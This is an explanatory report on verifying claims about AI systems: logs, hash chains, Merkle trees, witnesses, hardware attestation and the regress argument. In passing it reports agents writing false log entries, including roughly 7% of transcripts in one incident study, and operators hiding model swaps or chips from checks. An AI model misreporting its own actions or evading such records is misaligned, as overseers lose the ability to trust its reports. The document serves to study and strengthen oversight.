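# Hardware-rooted attestation and the regress problem in verifying AI systems

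## What counts as a record, an event and a check on an AI system

Companies and governments make claims about their AI systems that other people have reason to doubt. For example, a provider may say that it answered a customer's question with the model the customer paid for, or a state may say that its data centres are training nothing above an agreed size. AI verification is the work of finding out whether such claims are true. Verifiers can seldom watch the system run, so they rely mostly on records of what it did. One way to make those records harder to fake is hardware-rooted attestation, in which a chip signs a description of the software it has loaded with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The regress problem is the objection that a record is only as good as the evidence behind it, which is usually another record.

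### Events, records and checks

An event is something that happened. For example, a model produced an answer, an agent (an AI system that takes actions such as sending email) sent a message, or a chip spent an hour on a training job. A record is anything written to report that an event happened. The most familiar kind is a log, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks. Other records include sensor readings, signatures, audit reports and attestation quotes, which are signed statements that some processors issue from a walled-off region called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

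People can easily mistake a description of a system for a record of what it did. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) imagines a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them to outsiders. The firm's settings, which include an approval step, establish what the agent was able to do in March, but only records from that month can show whether anyone approved the emails it sent.

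Throughout this report, the operator is the party that runs the AI system and makes the claim. The verifier is the party that wants to know whether the claim is true, and may be a customer, an auditor, a regulator or a foreign government. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the operator the Prover, since an honest operator often wants to demonstrate its compliance as much as the verifier wants to see it.

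A check compares a claim with evidence and ends in a verdict. The claim has to be definite, and many are not. Zhao asks for four things to be specified before anyone examines the logs: the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding the verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. A claim that all of the agent's outgoing emails with attachments in March complied with version 3 of a named policy can meet these requirements. The verdict may then be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or cannot settle it.

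### The claims people want checked

The simplest claim about an AI system is which model answered a request. Most customers reach a model through an API, an interface that takes a request from a program and returns text. They pick a model by name, but nothing in the reply proves that the named model produced it. A provider can save money by substituting a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also describes how a provider might hide the substitution, for instance by mixing answers from both models or by recognising test questions and sending only those to the named model.

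There is good evidence that something like this happens among resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They tested 24 endpoints (each a particular model sold by a particular reseller) by fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to specially written prompts with those of known models. Eleven failed, and three more deviated substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. The endpoints came from only three services, chosen partly for their popularity, so the failure rate can't be generalized to the whole market. Fingerprinting is also probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues note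 that a match with some other model supports the suspicion of a swap but doesn't prove it.

Later work has made this sort of test cheap. The main difficulty is that honest providers run the same model with different settings, so the text varies even when no model has been swapped. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for that variation and looks for swaps that affect only one request in ten. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 US cents in API charges, it detected these swaps at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints.

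Tests like these need no record from the operator, because the returned text carries traces of the model that wrote it. For most other claims, the customer receives no such trace. A company might claim, for example, that a filter screened every request, or that it completed its own safety review before releasing a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check such claims about safeguards at the leading AI companies. The auditors would read mainly records, such as release checklists, escalation logs and notes of decisions, and would also interview staff.

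Operators of agents also claim to log every action. In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records would settle any particular claim. It also does not specify how an outsider would establish that a log is complete, meaning that it holds every relevant action.

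The last kind of claim concerns how much computing an operator used, and for what. Governments are interested in these claims because training the most capable models requires large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects and so easier to control than data or algorithms. Counting chips can only partly verify such claims. Harack and colleagues observe that general-purpose hardware can run many different computations, so a verifier can learn little about the work under way from the size of a data centre and the type of chip inside it.

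### Hashes, signatures, hash chains and commitments

Four tools from cryptography appear in almost every scheme for protecting records. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always produces the same hash, and according to NIST's *message digest* entry, changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash serves as a fingerprint for the file.

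A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer uses a secret private key to compute the signature from the data (usually from its hash), and anyone can check it with the matching public key. NIST's *Digital Signatures* page lists two resulting assurances, that the claimed signer did sign the data and that nobody has modified it since. A signature on false data is still valid, because neither assurance covers whether the data was true when it was signed.

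A hash chain protects the order and content of a series of entries by including in each entry the hash of the one before. As a toy example, suppose a log lists how many external emails an agent sent each day: 3 on Monday, 5 on Tuesday and 2 on Wednesday. The toy hash rule is to add the day's count to the previous day's hash, multiply the sum by 7 and keep the last two digits.

- Monday: 3 × 7 = 21.
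- Tuesday: (21 + 5) × 7 = 182, which leaves 82.
- Wednesday: (82 + 2) × 7 = 588, which leaves 88.

Now someone changes Monday's figure from 3 to 1. Monday's hash becomes 07, but Tuesday's entry still contains the old value, 21, and the mismatch exposes the edit. To hide it the forger has to recalculate Tuesday, which gives 84, and then Wednesday, which gives 02. The chain is consistent again from end to end. Anyone who wrote down "88" on Wednesday evening will still catch the forgery, while a person who sees only the rewritten log will not. (With a hundred possible values, the toy rule would also let a forger hunt for a different entry with the same hash. Real hash functions have far too many values for that.)

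The idea is older than modern AI. As people moved documents onto media that anyone could edit, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to show when someone had created or last changed a digital file. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* describes procedures that would stop an author from back-dating a document even if the time-stamping service colluded with the author.

A commitment uses a hash to fix data now so that it can be revealed and checked later. An operator can send a verifier the hash of a model file today, which reveals almost nothing about the file's contents, and hand over the file itself in six months. The verifier then hashes the file and compares the two hashes to check that it is the one the operator had at the start. If the data is short or guessable, the operator first mixes in a secret random number, since otherwise the verifier could hash guesses until one matched. Harack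 and colleagues describe a way to reveal less data, in which the operator commits to many pieces and the verifier picks a small fraction for the operator to reveal. Because the operator does not know which pieces the verifier will pick, it has to keep all of them ready for inspection.

### One email and the records above it

These tools are usually layered, with each new record depending on the one before it. In the case of Zhao's imaginary firm, its agent emails a document to an outside press address on 6 March 2026. The agent's software logs the action, the firm signs the log, an auditor reports on it, and a regulator files the report.

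| Layer | What it contains | Who writes it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The event | The agent sends the email | No one; this is the act itself | No one, once it has happened |
| 2. The log entry | Time, recipient, hash of the attachment, any approval | The operator's software | The operator, or anyone who controls the machine |
| 3. The signature | A signature over the chained log | The holder of the signing key, here the operator | The key holder, by changing the log and signing again |
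| 4. The audit report | The auditor's findings about the log | The auditor | The auditor; the operator can influence it through what it hands over |
| 5. The regulator's file | The report and its date of receipt | The regulator | The regulator's staff |

The signature at layer 3 prevents an intruder, the auditor or the regulator from changing the log unnoticed. It constrains the operator much less, because the operator holds the key. If the auditor or another outsider has an earlier hash of the log, as with the "88" above, the operator can no longer rewrite the entries covered by that hash unnoticed. The operator could still have written a false entry originally.

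How much the report at layer 4 adds depends on what the auditor could examine. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. The operator has less influence over the records towards the top of the stack, but the people who write those records also have less direct knowledge of the email. The regulator has read a report, the auditor has read a log, and only the operator's software, of all the authors in the table, was present when the email was sent.

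### A data centre with 10,000 chips

An email has a recipient who could, in principle, confirm it, but computing inside a data centre does not. From here on, this report uses a slightly simplified version of an example from Gloria Z (2026), *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. An operator declares that a data centre with 10,000 AI chips runs only inference on one approved model. Inference means using a finished model to produce answers. Training means adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make a new or more capable model. The same chips can do both inference and training.

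To support the declaration, the operator supplies a log of workloads. Each entry records that a certain server took input X, ran model M and produced output Y at a certain time, with hashes in place of the data to keep users' conversations private. Gloria Z divides the verifier's task into three parts. The verifier has to check that the entries are accurate, so that none names the approved model when a different one ran, that the work they describe complies with the policy, and that they account for all the computing or at least put a tight limit on what is missing.

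An operator could account truthfully for 99% of its computing and still cross a treaty's threshold within the agreement's first year. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, sets a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Suppose an operator hides 1% of its capacity, equal to 100 chips, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together, the hidden chips would perform 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach the threshold in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days and calls the calculation very rough. Real training runs get less out of a chip than its nominal speed, and at a third of that speed the hidden chips would take nearly a year.

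### A commercial audit and a treaty between rivals

How much evidence the verifier needs for the 10,000 chips depends on who the operator is and what it can do. In a commercial audit, the operator is a company, which is likely to cheat by cutting corners, such as serving a cheaper model, skipping a safeguard, or tidying a log before the auditor arrives. The company controls its software, its staff, and much of what outsiders see, but it usually has no control over the firm that made its chips, and it answers to courts and customers. Auditors can therefore often take some of what the company tells them on trust. At the second of the four audit levels described by Brundage and colleagues, auditors gather direct evidence over several months but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The paper puts the cost of this level at about $1 million or more, compared with $300,000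 to $600,000 for the lowest level, with wide uncertainty about both figures.

Under a treaty, the operator is a state or a state-backed company, and the verifier is its rival. Gloria Z lists what this changes. The operator may have had physical access to the data centre long before any inspector, it may have leverage over the chip maker, and it can draw on intelligence services. Parties that would monitor each other in commerce, such as the chips' owner and the model's developer, may be colluding or may be the same body. Staff are also a weaker source of evidence, since a state can keep anyone who has seen a violation away from the inspectors. Harack and colleagues therefore plan for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that follows the rules only where breaking them might be detected.

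A treaty verifier is also allowed to see less. A company can show an auditor confidential files under a non-disclosure agreement, but a state will not let a rival read what its military or intelligence services ask their models. The declaration about the 10,000 chips is partly a negative claim, that nothing else is running. Harack and colleagues note that a state can prove it has a capability by using it but has no comparably simple way to prove it lacks one.

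Brundage and colleagues call their top level "treaty-grade". It is meant for this setting, though they think domestic regulators may come to need it as well. It would combine evidence from the chips with unannounced inspections, several independent teams of auditors, and destructive testing of sample hardware for signs of tampering. In January 2026 they thought it was not yet feasible but might be ready by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

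## The regress argument against verification by records

The operator of the 10,000 chips can give a verifier a workload log, a signature over the log, and an auditor's report that the signature is valid. According to the regress argument, neither these documents nor more of the same kind would establish what the chips did. In its stronger form, the argument concerns only stacks of records whose first entry comes from the party under suspicion. A looser form, which holds that nobody can know anything about the past because any record might be false, is easy to dismiss.

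### The argument in five premises

1. The verifier was not present at the event, so every check of the operator's claim consults a record.
2. A record is only as good as its writer. It matches the event only if the writer was able and willing to make it match.
3. The operator controls whoever or whatever writes the first record, and can therefore leave the event out or describe it falsely.
4. Any further record, such as a signature or an audit report, depends on the first record for its content. If the first record is false, the further record seals or repeats the falsehood and still passes its own checks.
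5. The same holds for a record about that record, and so on, however many anyone adds.

It follows that no finite stack of such records establishes the event.

The argument uses a demanding standard, under which records establish an event only if the verifier could not have had them had the event gone otherwise. It needs only the possibility that a dishonest operator could hand over a stack of records that looks as good as an honest operator's. It does not assume that operators usually lie or that most logs are false. This possibility also hurts honest operators, since nothing in their own files can prove their honesty.

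Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, gives a case that fits premises 2 to 4. An operator tells a regulator that it runs a particular, audited version of a model. Its agent keeps a signed record of each action, who authorised it and what resulted. If someone quietly swaps the model, or modifies the machine to disable a safety filter, the software can keep producing well-formed, correctly signed records. The signature shows that the software holding the key produced the record, but not what that software was, so "the witness is also the suspect", as Sokolov puts it. The agent itself can also introduce false entries. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, found small-scale false entries in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated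 from a July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

There are four main answers to the argument, and each rejects a particular premise.

| Answer | Premise rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside witnesses | 3, that the operator controls the first writer | Somebody else, such as the team running a mail gateway, records the same event independently |
| A root of trust in hardware | 3 again, on different grounds | The writer sits inside the operator's machine, but the chip maker designed it so that the operator cannot rewrite it |
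| Physical measurement from outside the chip | 1, that the verifier was not present | The verifier's own instrument was there and took a reading |
| Many independent layers | 5, that adding records changes nothing | Records with separate writers are harder to falsify together than one at a time |

Premise 2 needs a qualification, because some evidence has no writer. In *A Non-Idealised Account of Records*, Mason uses "record" in a wider sense that includes footprints and branches broken by passing animals. On her account, a record is something whose present state is robustly correlated with a past event, meaning that the correlation survives the small disturbances (noise) that everything undergoes. Redundancy usually makes the correlation robust. A single blue pixel in a photograph could be an error, but a large patch of blue pixels is good evidence of sky. Likewise, a tracker can identify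 a footprint from part of the heel.

Mason's account helps explain why an operator's log is weak evidence. The log is correlated with the event only while the operator wants it to be. Extra copies protect against errors that affect each copy separately, but an operator can put the same falsehood into all of them. A working chip, however, draws power and gives off heat whether or not anyone logs the work, though an operator may try to disguise those traces. Premise 2 is therefore true of logs and reports, but not of everything a verifier could use as evidence.

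### Checkers above and the gap below

People often conflate two problems under the name "regress". The first is that an auditor may be careless or corrupt and so seems to need another auditor, who needs another, and so on without end. The second is the record–event gap, the step where an event becomes its first record, which is a single step and involves no endless series.

Policy discussions mostly concern the first problem. In September 2024 Zweifel-Keegan, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asked whether governments that rely on audits of AI should also "audit the audit of the audits". The article discussed the AI Civil Rights Act, a US Senate bill with at least six kinds of mandatory assessment. For example, a company using an algorithm for decisions about jobs or housing would review it every year. If the review found a harm, the company would hire an independent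 auditor for a full assessment, and the algorithm's developer would then collect and review the assessments from all its customers. Zweifel-Keegan noted that the bill did not directly address who would audit the auditors.

Even a perfect auditor who arrives in December can test the algorithm only as it is in December. To learn what it did in March, the auditor has to rely on records made in March. If those records are false, even an accurate report of their contents will misstate what the algorithm did.

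The reverse case is much less serious. If the log is true and complete but the auditor is incompetent, the regulator can send another auditor, who will find the same log and may read it better. Mistakes in the upper layers can be corrected as long as the lower layers survive, but rereading the log will not recover anything it omits.

The toy hash chain from the previous section shows why a seal can't reveal an entry that was wrong when it was logged. Suppose the agent really sent four emails on Monday and its software logged three. The chain still ends in 88, and an outsider who wrote that number down will find no mismatch, because nobody edited the log afterwards. The firm can sign the chain, an auditor can confirm the signature, and a regulator can file the audit report, and every check will pass even though Monday's figure is wrong.

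Developers of logging systems know about this problem. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), for example, describes a vendor's ledger of every decision to allow or refuse an agent's action. The ledger is a hash chain whose entries the vendor signs with a key that never leaves a key-management service. Customers can export a package of entries and check it with an independent tool, without involving the vendor's systems. But every entry in a package can verify even if the package isn't the whole record, so an export has to state what period it covers and whether it is complete. If the software can't tell whether the export is complete, it has to answer "false". The developers originally got this wrong and later fixed it. They also concede that infrastructure under an operator's control still signs the record, a weakness they have not fixed.

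### The same records in different worlds

Zhao turns the problem at the bottom of the regress into a short proof, starting from a model with two kinds of writer. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit an action that falls within the claim, but it never records an action it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records.

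A "world" is one possible history of the period, including its records, that fits this model. A decision rule reads some of the records and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable", the last meaning that the records do not settle the claim. A rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

The lemma says that if two worlds contain the same records, as far as the rule reads them, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule has to return "undecidable" in both. The proof takes three steps:

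- The rule sees the same input in both worlds, so it returns the same verdict in both.
- That verdict can't be "supported", which would be wrong in the world where the claim is false.
- It can't be "contradicted" either, which would be wrong in the world where the claim is true.

In Zhao's illustration, an agent sends two emails in the first world, both with valid permission. In the second world, it sends the same two emails and a third without permission, which it leaves out of its log. Because the two logs are identical, a sound rule that uses only the log must return "undecidable" even in the first world, where the firm has done nothing wrong.

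Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and its workload log has entries for only 9,900 of them. The other 100 might be switched off for repair, in which case the declaration that the data centre runs only inference on the approved model is true. They might instead be training a new model, which would make the declaration false. The log would be the same in both cases, so the verifier can't use it to tell whether the declaration is true.

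The first of two corollaries concerns coverage, or whether the records capture every relevant action. Suppose that, in every world, the agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record that the rule reads. Then a sound rule never returns "supported". If the claim is already false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, the agent could have taken the extra action and the audited party could have omitted it from its own records. The claim would then be false and the records unchanged, so the lemma applies. This corollary always covers a rule that reads only the audited party's own records.

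The second corollary distinguishes completeness from integrity, where integrity means only that nobody has altered the entries. Under the same conditions as before, signatures and hash chains cannot justify a verdict of "supported", even when an outsider holds an earlier hash of the entries. An omitted action changes neither the entries nor the hash, so the checks still pass. Zhao cites an experiment consistent with this, in which a hash chain over the log that an agent's software kept about itself flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications. Similarly, if only the agent records that a person approved an email, the same records could exist even if nobody approved it.

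Financial auditors have long used this distinction. As Zhao points out, the international auditing standards separate occurrence, whether the recorded transactions took place, from completeness, whether the books include every transaction. To test completeness, auditors start with evidence from outside the books, such as third-party confirmations, and trace it into the books. A company's customers and bank normally have their own records of its sales. By default, an agent's log has no outside record to be checked against, because the agent writes the log and nobody else records each action.

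The lemma's model assumes, in the verifier's favor, that outside writers never make mistakes and that the audited party never invents anything. The negative results don't depend on these assumptions. If the audited party could also falsify entries, there would only be more pairs of worlds with the same records, and support would be harder still. The proof relies on the gap at the bottom, not on a chain of checkers of any length. The upward regress appears only when someone tries to close that gap by adding layers on top.

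The lemma also covers only sound rules, meaning rules that are never wrong, and few real audits promise that. A verifier who accepts a small risk of error may reasonably treat a log as some evidence, particularly where the operator has little to gain by lying. The corollaries give only necessary conditions for a log to support a claim. Even an independent gateway log is not sufficient if the agent can send email without going through the gateway.

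### One exception against a whole record

The lemma makes it hard to support a claim, but a verifier can still refute one, and Zhao also proves that a single exception can suffice. For example, a policy might require a grant for every external email, where a grant is a permission that a separate server issues and logs. If the records show an email that falls within the claim, and the server's log is complete for the relevant period but contains no grant covering that email, then "contradicted" is the right verdict in every world with those records. The email was sent, because in this model neither kind of writer records actions that did not happen. If there had been a grant, the complete log would contain it.

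The asymmetry arises because the claim is about every email in March. One counterexample disproves it, but any number of good examples could still leave out a bad one. The declaration about the data centre has the same form. An authentic record of one training job on one server would contradict it, but ten million accurate entries about inference would not show what the unlisted chips were doing.

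The reverse is true of a claim that something happened at least once. If a company says that it ran a certain safety test before releasing a model, one authentic record of the test supports the claim, but a critic would need a complete record of the company's testing, with no such test in it, to refute the claim. Negative claims, such as "no other model ran", are equivalent to "every" claims, which is partly why treaty declarations are harder to check than a statement that a test took place.

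Refuting a claim of compliance can also require complete records. When the violation is a missing approval, the verifier needs a complete log of approvals. If the firm has lost the log for the hour in question, the approval may have been given even though no record of it remains. An email to an address on a forbidden list is sufficient evidence by itself, because sending it breaks the rule.

The exception also has to be authentic, which isn't guaranteed outside Zhao's model. An intruder could plant an entry, and software that signs whatever reaches the log would sign it. Still, seals are more useful for refuting claims than for supporting them. Once an operator has signed an entry and an outsider holds its hash, the operator can't quietly withdraw it if it turns out to be damaging. An auditor can then rely on the entry much as a court relies on an admission, which carries more weight because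 it goes against the speaker's own interest.

### The ancient trilemma

The regress argument resembles an older problem about justification. Anyone who gives a reason for a belief can be asked for a reason for that reason. The philosophical chapter *The Regress Problem* traces the challenge to Sextus Empiricus, the ancient sceptic, and to Diogenes Laertius, who connected it with "Agrippa and his school". It seems the questioning can only continue forever, return to a claim already made, or stop at an assumption with no reason behind it.

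The regress argument's three outcomes, an endless chain, a circle and an unsupported stopping point, all have counterparts in verification. The chain is endless if every auditor needs another auditor to check it. The evidence is circular when an agent's log and the approval log are each used to show that the other is accurate, and the same software writes both. The unsupported stopping point is a component that the verifier has decided to trust, such as a key inside a chip. Sokolov, who argues for hardware attestation, admits that it moves the question of trust without resolving it, because the verifier must now trust the chip maker's statements about its product and the independence of whoever appraises the evidence.

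Philosophers have defended each of the three outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* calls the positions infinitism, which accepts the endless chain, coherentism, which holds that beliefs can support each other in a web, and foundationalism, which holds that some beliefs need no further support. Foundationalism most resembles the case for a hardware root, and coherentism most resembles the case for many independent layers. The resemblance to coherentism is only partial, because agreement between two records is weak evidence if one party wrote both. The verifier also needs to know where the records came from.

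Some regresses are harmless, such as the endless series of natural numbers, in which every number has a successor. A regress is a problem when each member of the series has some property only because it got it from the next. The encyclopedia illustrates this with borrowed sugar. Anne borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends, the last person supplied the sugar. If it never ends, Anne has a bag of sugar and nobody has gone without one, so the sugar seems to have come from nowhere.

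A real chain of records is short and finite, running from the regulator's file down to the operator's software. The difficulty is that it ends with the operator, whose claim is the one in doubt.

As an objection to logs, then, the trilemma proves too much, because it applies equally to an outside witness's records, a sensor reading, and an inspector's memory. On its own, it gives no reason to treat a bank's confirmation of a payment as better evidence than the payer's own ledger. It does show that a verifier will always end up assuming something, but defenders of hardware roots can accept that, as Sokolov does. They disagree with critics about which assumptions are reasonable for a given operator. The trilemma doesn't help settle that question, but premise 3 of the regress argument, about who controls the first writer, bears on it directly.

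### Proofs, programs and past events

Two more recent arguments sound closer to the subject because they are about checking AI. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) considers any checker of proofs, whether a mathematician, a program, or the mathematical community as a whole. Any checker can make mistakes, so another has to check it, and so on until no checkers are left. Having a checker verify itself doesn't solve the problem, because the error that makes it unreliable may also make it report that it is correct. Yampolskiy notes that the chain typically ends with a single human, whose inner workings nobody can verify. He extends the argument to software, which can be treated as a kind of proof, and then to the behaviour of AI systems. He concludes that complete certainty is impossible, though more checking can keep raising the probability that a result is right.

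This upward regress arises from fallibility, not dishonesty. A proof also differs from a past event because every checker can read all of it, so a second mathematician may notice a step that the first one missed. Suppose ten auditors each overlook a visible flaw one time in ten, independently of each other. All ten will overlook it about once in ten billion cases. But if the flaw is an email missing from the log, and they read only the log, all ten will miss it every time. Yampolskiy's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt any single checker of a log, but it does not show that the log differs from what happened, or that an honest first record is impossible.

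Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a stronger claim, based on undecidability, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper builds on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single algorithm can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has the property. Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to AI systems that rewrite themselves and proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself.

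He then considers a tower of supervisors, in which a second AI checks the first, a third checks the second, and so on. He argues that a supervisor able to examine everything a general AI might do must be just as general. If each supervisor also rewrites itself, verifying the verifier runs into the original problem again at every level. On this view, the top supervisor in a finite tower is uncertified, and adding levels without end never reaches one where certification becomes possible.

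The result is limited even on its own subject. It assumes that the supervisors rewrite themselves, so it does not cover a fixed checking program. It also rules out only a procedure that works for all systems, so someone might still prove a property of one particular system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that certifying a single, fixed, finite structure is decidable by searching through every case, although the search may take far too long in practice.

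The argument proves very little about records of past events. Whether an agent sent an email on 6 March is a single yes-or-no question, and no such question is undecidable in the technical sense, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. The verifier doesn't know which program is right, and an infinitely fast computer wouldn't help, since it would be reading the same log. Zhao's verdict therefore uses "undecidable" in a sense unrelated to Rice's theorem. One more record, from a writer the operator doesn't control, could settle whether the email was sent, but no additional fact about one system would produce the general algorithm that Rice's theorem excludes.

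The arguments about programs bear on records indirectly, through premise 2. To rely on a logging component, a verifier needs to know that it will record every email it should, including emails not yet sent. That is a prediction about a program's behaviour, which is the kind of claim both Yampolskiy and Gumbau Mezquita discuss. Such a prediction is much easier to justify for a short program that never changes than for a general AI that rewrites itself, which is a reason to keep whatever writes the first record small, fixed and separate from the agent.

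## The case for outside witnesses and second record-keepers

One answer to the regress argument is to have somebody other than the operator write the record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) argues that when the truth of a record matters, law, science and commerce have long relied on a writer who was present at the event but independent of the party it concerns. The paper proposes that any service an AI agent deals with should sign a receipt for each interaction, encrypt it for the agent's owner, and post it to a public log.

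Outsiders can help as witnesses or as second writers. A witness holds a fingerprint of the operator's log, so the operator can't change the log later without being caught. A second writer keeps a separate account of the same events, which can reveal what the operator left out of the log or made up. Witnesses are easier to arrange, but only a second writer addresses the gap between the log and what actually happened.

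### How a Merkle tree works

An outsider who wrote down the last hash of a hash chain can catch a later edit, but only by checking every entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) reported that proving one event belongs to a log of 80 million might take an 800 MB extract from a hash chain, while their own design needed 3 KB. Their design uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, is left.

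Suppose an agent sends 3 external emails on Monday, 5 on Tuesday, 2 on Wednesday and 4 on Thursday. In this toy scheme, each day's hash is its email count times 7. To combine two hashes, add the left one to twice the right one, multiply the sum by 7 and keep the last two digits.

- The four days: 21, 35, 14 and 28.
- Monday and Tuesday: (21 + 70) × 7 = 637, which leaves 37.
- Wednesday and Thursday: (14 + 56) × 7 = 490, which leaves 90.
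- The root: (37 + 180) × 7 = 1,519, which leaves 19.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log with a given root. Say an auditor holds only the root, 19, and wants to confirm that Tuesday's count was 5. The operator sends the count and two hashes, 21 for Monday and 90 for the later pair. The auditor hashes 5 to get 35, combines 21 with 35 to get 37, and combines 37 with 90 to get 19. If the operator had claimed a count of 1 for Tuesday, the same steps would have given 75, not 19. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 80 million entries needs a proof of about 27 hashes.

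A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown, with every old entry still in place. The root was 37 on Tuesday evening and 19 on Thursday evening. The operator sends the hash 90, and anyone can check that 37 and 90 combine to give 19. If the operator had meanwhile changed Monday's count from 3 to 1, Thursday's root would have been 33, which doesn't match the result of combining 37 and 90.

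### What a witness catches

A witness keeps the latest root it has seen for a log and signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Valsorda points out in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that this takes little work, since the witness stores one root per log and never reads the entries.

A witness that routinely keeps a log's root can catch later edits. For example, anyone with access to both the database and the signing key behind the vendor's ledger in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* could rewrite its history and sign it again. Only a customer who had kept an earlier export would notice. A witness could notice too, without anyone having to remember to ask for an export. One witness is enough to catch such edits, according to *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a post from Transparency.dev, a community of people who build such logs.

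Consistency proofs alone can't catch a split view, in which the operator keeps two logs and shows one to customers and the other to auditors. Each log is append-only, so each passes its proofs, and the fraud shows only when somebody compares the two logs' roots. Crosby and Wallach therefore have users send every root they receive to auditors, and assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. In newer systems, users' software rejects any root that too few witnesses have signed.

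Valsorda's example is a public directory of encryption keys, whose software accepts a root if any two of three named witnesses have signed it. One dishonest witness could help the log present a split view, although Valsorda writes that this would take a quorum of witnesses. The dishonest witness could sign one version of the log together with one honest witness and a second version together with the other, and neither honest witness would see anything wrong. Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the directory and one of the three witnesses. An auditor could close the loophole by requiring all three signatures.

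The count that matters is the number of independent organisations watching, which can be much smaller than the number of machines. Transparency.dev reports that custodians hold 15 purpose-built witness devices, but a single team, TrustFabric at Google, is responsible for all of them.

Witnesses cannot establish that the entries are true, no matter how many there are. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* states that "Lies can also be recorded in logs." If a log left out one of Monday's emails, every witness would still sign its root.

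### Certificate Transparency

The web has relied on public Merkle logs for more than a decade. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a domain. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a certificate to someone who doesn't control the domain. Certificate Transparency uses public logs to expose such certificates.

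In the process that Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* describes, the certificate authority sends a draft of the certificate to several public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. The authority attaches the timestamps to the finished certificate, and Chrome and Safari both require at least two. Services called monitors read the logs and alert domain owners to new certificates for their domains.

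The logs are useful as evidence because the main browsers require certificates to be logged. An authority can still issue a certificate without logging it, but those browsers won't accept it, so the authority has little to gain.

The system has two weak points. The first is that a misbehaving log can show different versions of itself to different people, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, as Laurie, Messeri and Stradling concede in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021). Witnesses are a remedy for this. The second is that somebody has to read the entries and recognise a bad one, and for a certificate that is usually the owner of the domain. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. In *Addressing the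 unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare reports that it learned of them only at the start of September 2025, a year and a half after the first was issued. It found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

Anyone who proposes a public log for AI systems has to say who would recognise false entries, as a domain owner does. For an agent's emails, it might be the recipient or the employee named on an approval. A data centre's workload log contains hashes in place of the inputs and outputs, so it is hard to think of anyone outside the data centre who could recognise a false entry.

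### Records that agents' software writes about itself

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the gap between records and events matters for AI agents. They studied harnesses, the programs that run agents. A harness passes messages to and from the model, carries out the actions the model specifies, and writes the record of the run.

They began by auditing the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. None had one, though three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A second model, from another company, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed. Human annotators didn't check this part of the audit, which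 excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

Sealing these records wouldn't solve the problem. In the experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by one harness, aider, and then made aider write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records still passed the hash-chain check.

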